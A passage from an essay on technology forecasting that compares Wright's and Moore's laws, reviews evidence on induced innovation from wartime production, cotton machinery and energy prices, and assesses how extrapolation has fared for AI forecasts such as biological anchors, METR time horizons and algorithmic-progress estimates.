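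Habit can also produce an abrupt change. Suppose the laboratory ignores B until A stops improving in year 12, at a cost of about $16 million. By then B costs about $2.4 million, so even with $5 million in switching costs the laboratory can reach its milestone immediately. Outsiders who had tracked only A would see a sudden jump just after progress seemed to have ended. This could happen only if someone else had improved B in the meantime, as the makers of graphics chips did for neural networks. If B improves only through use, as under Wright's law, it will still cost $10 billion when the laboratory looks at it.

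The economist's reply makes the model more realistic but can make it impossible to test. A modeller can say that switching must have cost more than $9 million if a laboratory stays with A, and less if it moves to B. Kennedy's frontier of possible inventions had the same weakness.

To avoid this, the modeller has to estimate the switching cost beforehand, from the price of new equipment and the time needed to retrain staff. The model then makes testable predictions. A new laboratory has no old equipment to replace, so it should adopt B before an established one does. A laboratory's past spending on A should affect its choice only through equipment and skills it can still use. And a laboratory should work as hard to gain $1 million as to avoid losing $1 million, whereas Rosenberg suspected that firms respond more strongly to threats.

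## When the two models draw the same curve, and what separates them

We can test a model of people's choices against a simple trend only where the two make different predictions, and they may agree for decades. Wright's law and Moore's law are the simplest example. A straight line on a logarithmic plot can fit both, but a firm or a government can speed up progress by ordering more units only under Wright's law.

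### Why the two laws look alike

Devendra Sahal explained this in 1979. Suppose cumulative production x grows at a constant rate g:

x(t) = x(0) × e^(gt)

Substituting this into Wright's law, p = p(1) × x^(−w), gives

p(t) = p(1) × x(0)^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

Only the last factor changes over time. The product of the others is the starting cost, so this is the Moore's law form with μ = −wg.

For example, suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which makes w about 0.32. If production grows by 40% a year, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate. Cost is then multiplied by 1.4^(−0.32), or 0.90, each year, so it falls by about 10%. If production grows by only 10% a year, cost falls by about 3% a year, because cumulative production takes about seven years to double instead of two.

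A fall in costs over time can also look like learning by doing. If costs fall by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and production grows by 40% a year, someone who plots cost against cumulative production will find a steady fall of about 20% per doubling and may conclude that learning by doing caused it.

Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 technologies. They also compared each technology's w, estimated directly, with the value that Sahal's formula implies, and the two agreed closely. The data of Lafond and colleagues on 51 technologies show the same thing. These are four of them, with annual changes on a logarithmic scale:

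| Product | Fall in cost | Growth in cumulative production | Implied w | w estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Ethylene | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Aluminium | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Wind turbines fit worst because their production was very erratic. But cumulative production often grows smoothly even when annual production is erratic, because one good or bad year changes the running total only a little. The annual growth rate of magnesium production, for instance, had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for the growth rate of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law can forecast much better than Moore's only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal. It fluctuates little in most industries, which explains why the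 two laws did almost equally well in the forecasting tests.

A few technologies have improved steadily while the effort behind them did not grow steadily. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites such cases as a sign that Moore's law is fundamental in the long run and doesn't depend on "effort" variables, such as the total number of patents. This is some evidence for trend extrapolation. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and a technology can benefit from work in other fields that its patent count leaves out.

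Sahal's algebra also applies to research. If performance depends on a power of research spending, or of the number of researchers, and that input grows exponentially, performance will grow exponentially too. We should therefore expect a long straight line on a log scale both if progress happens regardless of what people choose and if it depends entirely on choices that change at a steady rate.

### Cheaper products sell more

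Even a good fit to Wright's law can mislead, because lower costs reduce prices, which raises demand. Nordhaus used a small model to make this criticism of learning curves. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) sets out the model in full.

Suppose that making more units does not lower an industry's costs, which fall by 5% a year because of advances elsewhere. Suppose also that each 1% fall in price raises demand by 2%, and that demand would grow by 5% a year even if the price stayed the same. Production then grows by 2 × 5% + 5% = 15% a year. Anyone who plots cost against cumulative production will estimate w as 5/15, or one third, which means that costs fall by 21% with each doubling. That is close to the classic figure for aircraft, even though a government could not lower this industry's unit costs by doubling its orders.

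When production grows steadily, time and cumulative production rise together so closely that an analysis including both gives very unstable estimates of how much each one matters. This helps explain the erratic forecasts of the Nordhaus formula, which combines the two.

### Switching routes bends the line

So far there has been only one route. If researchers can switch between several, and the cost of each falls at its own constant rate, the cost-minimising model predicts a particular shape. On a logarithmic plot, route i is a straight line:

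log C_i(t) = log C_i(0) − k_i × t

where k_i is the rate at which its cost falls. Researchers use whichever route is cheapest, so the cost they pay follows the lowest line at each date. A route that starts out more expensive can become the cheapest only if its cost is falling faster than the current leader's. Every switch therefore makes the overall decline steeper. If three routes get cheaper by 10%, 20% and 30% a year and each leads in turn, the lowest cost falls by 10% a year at first, then by 20%, then by 30%. It bends downward, as it did when route B overtook route A.

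Many real trends don't bend like this, even in industries that have changed their methods several times. If the overall trend is steady and each switch happens where two cost curves cross, progress within each route must be slowing.

Suppose that a new route cuts costs by 40% in its first year as the leader, then by 33%, 25% and 15%. After four years the cost is about 26% of what it was, an average fall of 29% a year. If every four years another route takes over at the current cost and goes through the same stages, a chart with one point every four years will show a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An engineer who works on the current route in its fourth year sees progress slowing. A forecaster who extends the overall trend expects costs to keep falling by 29% a year, and will be right if the next route is ready. If it isn't, costs might fall by only 8% the following year, and the forecaster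 could not have predicted this from the overall record.

An exception arises if each route improves at a constant 20% a year and every new route immediately cuts the cost by more than a third. The overall trend would look much the same when measured every four years, but it would have a step at every switch. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs separate annual cost data for each route.

### What happens when growth stops

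The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes abruptly. Suppose a product costs $100, its cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and its production has grown by 40% a year for a long time. Then orders level off, and production stays at its current rate. Under Moore's law, the product will cost $34 in ten years. Under Wright's law, it will cost $65, because each year's output adds a smaller percentage to the cumulative total. Before orders levelled off, we could not have determined which forecast to believe from any amount of data on this product.

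Prices and budgets work in the same way. If wages rise by 3% a year for fifty years, engineers' responses to rising wages are already part of the trend. But if the price of energy jumps by a third in two years, only the cost-minimising model predicts that inventors will change what they work on. The best tests use changes caused by something outside the technology, such as a war or an oil embargo. Otherwise the invention might have caused the price change.

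### American war production

The Second World War produced this kind of break. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders then levelled off and fell, so production was far from exponential. Demand depended mostly on battlefield needs. In March 1942, the War Production Board listed speed of delivery first among its criteria for placing contracts and did not include price.

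Lafond and colleagues collected three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has contract prices for branches of the War Department. They then estimated how much of each decline in hours, costs or prices was associated with cumulative production and how much with time alone.

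| Data | Average fall per month | Share due to time | Fall per doubling of cumulative production, apart from time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

On average, experience and time contributed about equally, and the version published in 2022 reaches the same conclusion. With that split, the $100 product whose orders levelled off would cost about $47 after ten years, roughly midway between the two forecasts.

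Individual products varied a lot. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the hours needed per car kept falling. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled back production. The effect of experience on contract prices disappeared when Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure.

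The study provides evidence about the speed of progress but almost none about its direction, since factories were mostly making fixed designs in large numbers. Large orders made costs fall faster than they would have otherwise, so an extrapolator who ignored the orders would have been wrong. But a substantial part of the decline didn't depend on how many units of a product had been made. That part may still have been within someone's control, because it includes anything that improved all the products together, and federal research spending, which the data leave out, was growing very fast.

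### Cotton machines in the American Civil War

British cotton is one of the clearest cases of a shock that could change the direction of technological progress. In 1860 the United States supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India 17%. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British textile output fell by as much as half, and mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian cotton to pieces.

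In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) used British patents from 1855 to 1876 to see whether inventors responded. He picked out three kinds of machine that dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, machines that open and beat the cotton, and carding machines that remove dirt. He compared them with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fibre, before, during and after the war.

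Patents for the three kinds of machine roughly tripled relative to the others. Before the war they made up about 4–6% of the patents in this group. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6% by 1867. Patents did not increase in the rest of the economy or in weaving, a later stage where the type of cotton mattered less.

A cost-minimising model could have predicted this change of direction without a full list of possible inventions. Anyone who knew where the mills' cotton would come from, and what was wrong with it, could have guessed which machines inventors would work on. Extending the pre-war trend would have missed the surge, though the pre-war share would have been a good forecast of the mix of patents in 1867.

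Patents are an imperfect measure of progress because many patented machines are never useful. Hanlon also counted the patents whose owners paid a fee after three years to keep them in force, which fewer than one in five did. These rose at least as much as patents in general, though the estimate is less certain because there are few of them. The order books of Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, show that the machines being sold changed too. The firm had made no gins before the war, then went through four designs in about four years.

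Hanlon also estimated that spinning mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, compared with under 10% of other cotton. By 1866–68, the figure for Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%. This is a rough calculation from national totals, and some of the improvement may have come from cleaner cotton or more practice, but it suggests that the new machines worked.

Prices provide a test of Acemoglu's theory, in which inventors may turn towards an input that has become more abundant. Indian cotton became much more plentiful relative to American cotton, and at first its relative price fell, as one would expect. The relative price recovered from late 1862 and then stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was still relatively abundant. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively more plentiful, but few inventors worked on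 them, and their relative prices stayed low.

In Acemoglu's model, this can happen only if mills could substitute one kind of cotton for the other fairly easily, with an elasticity of about 2 or more. An earlier estimate was 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5 but imprecise. The timing also doesn't quite fit, because the price began to recover before patenting peaked. Quick modifications to existing carding machines came before the new gins and might explain the early part of the recovery, which the gins can't.

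The evidence on the total rate of invention is weaker. Total patents for preparing and spinning cotton rose, while patents for the other technologies in that group didn't. We don't know what the additional inventors would have done without the war. They might have patented nothing, or worked in other fields that lost too few inventors for the change to be noticeable.

### Energy prices and patents

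Oil and fuel prices have provided more recent tests. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil shocks. A price rise can't produce many inventions if nobody has promising ideas, so he used citations between patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was and to separate its effect from that of prices.

Higher energy prices and better existing knowledge were both associated with statistically significant increases in energy-saving patents, though the effects were not necessarily large. Leaving out the measure of knowledge would have made the response to prices look too small. These results support the view that inventors respond to costs, but also the older objection to induced innovation that technological possibilities matter as much as incentives. A forecaster who knew only the path of energy prices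 would have missed part of what happened.

The car industry allows a comparison between firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. Aghion and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, assembled patents by car-industry firms across 80 countries over several decades. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen technologies as clean and the internal combustion engine as dirty. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to patent more clean technologies and fewer dirty ones.

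They also found that a firm's past patents influenced its new ones. A company with a long history in combustion engines was more likely to continue with them. This fits both the account of habit and local search and the account in which firms weigh costs and build on what they know. The same fuel price can therefore lead two companies to do different research, so a forecaster needs each company's history as well as the price.

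Neither result shows whether technology improved faster overall. Suppose a car company files 20 clean patents and 80 dirty ones a year. After fuel prices rise, it files 30 clean ones and 70 dirty ones. Clean patenting has gone up by half, but the total is still 100. The company may simply have moved engineers from dirty projects to clean ones. That shift could bring forward the milestone of a cheap electric car by years, but it might make no difference to the milestone of a cheap car of any kind, or even delay it.

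### Direction without speed

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied products on sale instead of patents. They recorded the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters listed in decades of Sears mail-order catalogues.

With this information they could distinguish three kinds of change. Manufacturers might learn to make an appliance that is cheaper to build and to run, which is overall progress. The extra cost of making an appliance more efficient might fall, which is a change in the direction of progress. Or a manufacturer might offer more efficient models that it already knew how to make, which involves no new technology.

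Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall rate of progress for any of the three products, but they did affect its direction for room air conditioners. In 1975, cutting a model's energy use by 10% added about 4% to its cost. A 10% rise in the price of electricity reduced that added cost by about a tenth, with a lag that Newell and colleagues set at three years to allow for redesign. The result for central air conditioners was similar but less certain. Water heaters showed no sign of an effect, perhaps because efficiency was already so expensive. Using 10% less gas added about 40% to the cost.

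Newell and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. Electricity prices actually rose by 24% and gas prices by 69% over the next twenty years, relative to the cost of making the appliances. The estimates run from 1973 to 1993, except those for central air conditioners, which end in 1988.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
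|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in average efficiency | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | none in this period | 68% |
| Remaining share | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. For example, energy prices added 8 percentage points to the efficiency of room air conditioners, with a standard error of 5. The averages count every model in the catalogue equally, however many people bought it, so they can rise just because a manufacturer drops its worst models. The government's minimum standards seem to have worked mainly in this way.

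A response to prices isn't always evidence of induced invention. Higher gas prices accounted for almost half of the efficiency gain in water heaters, but they had no detectable effect on the technology. Manufacturers were switching among models they could already make.

Prices also had little effect on the efficiency of the room air conditioners and water heaters on sale until the government required labels showing their energy use. Other things may have changed around the same time, but the labels are a plausible explanation because a manufacturer gains little from an efficient design if customers can't recognise one. A cost-minimising model that assumes buyers know their running costs would have predicted a response too early.

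Before energy prices rose, air conditioners and water heaters were getting cheaper to build faster than they were getting cheaper to run. The price rises of the 1970s and 1980s slowed or reversed this. Extending the earlier trend in efficiency would have given too low a forecast, but extending the overall rate of progress would have worked reasonably well, at least as far as energy prices were concerned.

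How much this matters depends on the milestone. If efficiency had improved at a steady rate after 1973, the average room air conditioner on sale would have become 20% more efficient in 14 years with the price rises that happened, and in nearly 19 years without them.

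## How extrapolation has fared in AI

AI forecasts have a much shorter record than forecasts for aircraft or solar modules, but some are now old enough to check. Cotra's 2020 forecast extended trends in inputs, mainly computation. Since 2025, many forecasters have instead extended the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures what AI can do.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

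She began by estimating how many operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used biology as a guide, hence the forecast's name, "biological anchors". Her main anchor was the amount of computation a human brain performs. The total also depends on how far ahead the AI has to plan, because learning to plan over weeks or years takes far more computation than learning from feedback within seconds. At the high end, she estimated all the computation that animals' brains had performed during evolution. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

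Next she projected how much the biggest developer would spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly algorithmic progress would reduce the number needed. Together these give

affordable effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

and the AI becomes affordable when this reaches the number of operations required.

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Suppose a transformative AI would need 10^35, a trillion times as many. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching 10^35 takes 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. If the AI needs ten times more operations, that adds less than two years. The growth rate matters much more. At 10.7-fold a year, reaching 10^35 takes under 12 years.

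Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an early review on Astral Codex Ten. Her median was later than the one in this example partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

### Would anyone take the expensive route?

Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the number of operations required depends on how much the builders know about making AI. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge will advance, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge, but there is a reliable chart only for the first.

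His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but strong AI did not follow.

Moravec's predicted date was too early. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's to be too late, because he thought that either the methods of 2020 would succeed sooner than she expected or researchers would find another approach first. He gave few dates of his own.

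Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism addressed assumptions the forecast explicitly did not make about how people would develop transformative AI. The title of another of his essays, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, summarises his view. If a developer could afford to reach the milestone by brute force in a given year, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. He also accepted that the forecast gave people who expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

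This is a good defence of Cotra's figure for 2100, but not of her figure for 2031. An upper limit on the date gives no reason to think an early date is unlikely, just as the trend in route A's cost couldn't show how soon route B would overtake it. Karnofsky also called the method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views, so he relied on it for more than a limit.

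### What happened to the inputs

By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with the forecast. John Crox used figures from Epoch AI to check a 2023 version of Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, applies his findings to Cotra's original. These are the annual growth rates:

| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
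| Training compute | × 2.8 | × 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | × 1.3 | × 3.0 |
| Effective compute | × 3.6 | × 10.7 |

Effective compute doubled about 3.4 times a year, compared with a forecast of 1.8 or 1.9. Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference.

The training compute forecast supports extrapolation. Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and price, and so more or less predicted the huge growth in data centres. They underestimated compute partly because they did not account for developers training each model for longer.

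The error in algorithmic progress is harder to assign to one side. Cotra said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then reduced the rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined test but not at a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. Even the unadjusted rate was far below 3.0. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of an easy image-recognition task, since methods for harder tasks have improved faster.

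Cotra therefore greatly underestimated how fast researchers would cut costs, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky warned about. But her formula can use the correct rate just as easily, so the error counts more against the data series she chose than against extrapolation itself.

AI methods have changed less than Yudkowsky expected, which favours Cotra. He expected a change too fundamental to count as algorithmic progress, like the invention of the aeroplane. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change had happened by 2026, because most of the improvement still came from larger data centres and better versions of deep learning. It counts reasoning models as a real change in the trend, but one too small to explain Cotra's error. Yudkowsky can reply that he had allowed for both possibilities, and that existing methods worked sooner.

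Davidson's version added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the date became 2030. This suggests that correcting a few inputs would have brought the forecast into line with current expectations, even without knowledge of any new route. The 2030 date isn't a successful prediction, since Crox made the correction with five years of hindsight and the milestone hasn't been reached.

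A more serious problem for extrapolators is that the original forecast was too narrow. Cotra had put the chance of a date as early as 2030 below 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values rather than ranges for the rates at which computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. In the example with a trillionfold gap, raising algorithmic progress alone from 1.3 to 3.0 cuts the wait from 22 years to 13. Farmer and Lafond's error formula allows for this kind of mistake.

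### The time-horizon record

A forecaster who extends a capability trend doesn't need to estimate how many operations the milestone will take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon for this purpose. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time. In simplified form it is

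chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. There were already signs of a faster pace from 2024, but few models to base it on. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates that used more long tasks. These are the doubling times under both versions:

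| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the revised figure since 2019 uses their original scores. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

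In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. Extending the original paper's long-run doubling time of 212 days from there gives a forecast of about 7 hours for November 2026. Using only the trend since 2024, which the paper put at a doubling time of 118 days, gives about 36 hours. The second forecast is much closer to 27 hours, even allowing for the change of tasks. Farmer and Lafond had found that longer histories gave better forecasts for older technologies, but here the older data made the forecast worse, as one would expect if the rate had really changed.

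Cotra, who now works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026, when the best horizon was about 5 hours. She describes what happened in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The trends she could have extended gave very different figures for the end of the year:

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
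| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for the horizon was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. By late November it was 27 hours, close to her original median.

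This isn't a clean test, because the year wasn't over and the tasks had changed. But she seems to have revised her forecast too far because of one very noisy measurement. She also had better evidence than that estimate alone, since Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once in six attempts, which left few tasks it couldn't do.

A different forecast from early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, was based on the cost of the new training methods. It predicted that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises a developer's total training compute by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but nearly quadruples the total if it starts at 30%. The argument is reasonable, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown in the 50% horizon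 so far. Simply extending the 2024–2025 trend would have given a better forecast up to that point.

The same post is more persuasive about costs. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons are about ten times longer than they would have been at the old rate, and developers achieved this without increasing their computing faster than before. Reasoning models were therefore a cheaper way to get AI to complete long tasks, as Yudkowsky's view of researchers would predict, even if they were not the new paradigm he had in mind.

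### How much of the acceleration is real?

Changing the tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, even though the AI models were the same. That raises the forecast growth over two years from about 21-fold to about 48-fold. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured by having people do them, and the rest were estimated.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both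 are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so that stretch probably made the acceleration look greater than it was at first. It can't explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, which came afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests extrapolation more broadly, fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers tested them by hindcasting, fitting each curve to data up to a past date and judging it mainly on its errors over the next six months.

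Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. For all three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we can't determine from this test the exact growth rate or whether it is still rising.

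The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

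The Capabilities Index shows how much the bend mattered. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, which is a gain of 5 points a year. Extending that line gives 137 for November 2025, but by then Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, more than three years ahead of the old trend. Someone who drew a new line in April 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, would have predicted about 159. That is still wrong, but by 5 points and not 17. (Epoch AI built the index later, so nobody could have made the earlier forecast at the time.)

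These results support the view that routes matter, since the curve that distinguished between two kinds of model beat the one that didn't. But Epoch AI's curves contain no costs, and in mid-2024 nobody outside the laboratories could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had been released. The timing also fits the explanation only loosely. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the bend in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the bend in METR's series to October. Developers were changing several things at once, including how much computation models used to answer questions.

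Progress may since have accelerated again. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The two explanations fit the index equally well, but they have different implications for what would happen if spending levelled off.

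### Benchmarks and real work

Even a perfectly measured trend may be a poor guide to the milestone people care about. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He says that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on them. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and a single mistake is seldom disastrous.

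METR accepts much of Witkin's criticism. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. By its definition, a two-hour task would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the work. AI agents also do worse on messier tasks. But METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with longer or shorter time horizons. The criticism is a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a forecast about jobs, but it doesn't explain why models' scores on these tasks have risen so quickly.

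Automatic scoring can greatly affect the result. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that recent AI agents had written to fix problems in real software projects. The code had passed the automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

A horizon at a high success rate is especially sensitive to such failures. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b is 1, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. If 15% of the answers that pass the test are unusable, regardless of task length, the 80% horizon falls to one hour. If 19% are unusable, it falls to 12 minutes, a twentieth of its original length.

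Naam's main argument uses records of how AI performs on research tasks inside two companies. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on the Capabilities Index and METR's data imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools did not change his conclusions much. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold because experts who know a project work faster than newcomers, but that would still leave a factor of three or four to explain.

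A constant gap would push back the forecast dates without making the forecasts useless. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A growing gap would be worse, because the delay would keep getting longer. Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

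OpenAI's own figures for longer tasks look better for extrapolation. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If b is 1, the 50% horizon was about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and had nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. This calculation is rough, and a different value of b would change the growth rate, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of success rate. At 50%, real work is about as far behind the benchmark as METR expected and is improving almost as fast, while at 80% it is further behind and improving more slowly.

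Which success rate matters depends on the work. If someone can check an answer in a minute, a model that is right half the time may save hours, but an agent that runs unattended for a week has to be more reliable. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and may give them harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Performance also varies greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered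 none of them useful, so there is not yet a trend to extrapolate for a milestone such as designing a good evaluation.

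## How fast a fixed AI capability gets cheaper

Time horizons show how much the best AI models can do, whatever they cost to develop. Forecasters can also fix a level of performance and measure how quickly the cost of reaching it falls. That rate is more directly relevant to the cost-minimising model, which implies that researchers will keep finding cheaper ways to reach a milestone after someone first reaches it.

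### Measuring the fall

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a test score and, for each date, find the least training compute used by any model that had reached it. The slope of a line fitted to these minimums on a logarithmic scale gives the rate of progress. If the minimum falls from 10^25 operations to 10^24 in a year, the rate is tenfold a year.

Suitable data are scarce because developers often keep their compute secret and many tests become too easy within a year or two. Most researchers have therefore fitted equations to data from models of differing ability.

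*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard sets of text. It separated the effect of larger models from that of better methods, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, the source of the common figure of "three times a year". The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to an annual fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

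*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead. Its equation is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

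The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on k. One family of Meta's models gives a k of 0.20 and 4-fold progress a year, while another gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k means that compute adds less to capability, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6-fold to 9-fold a year.

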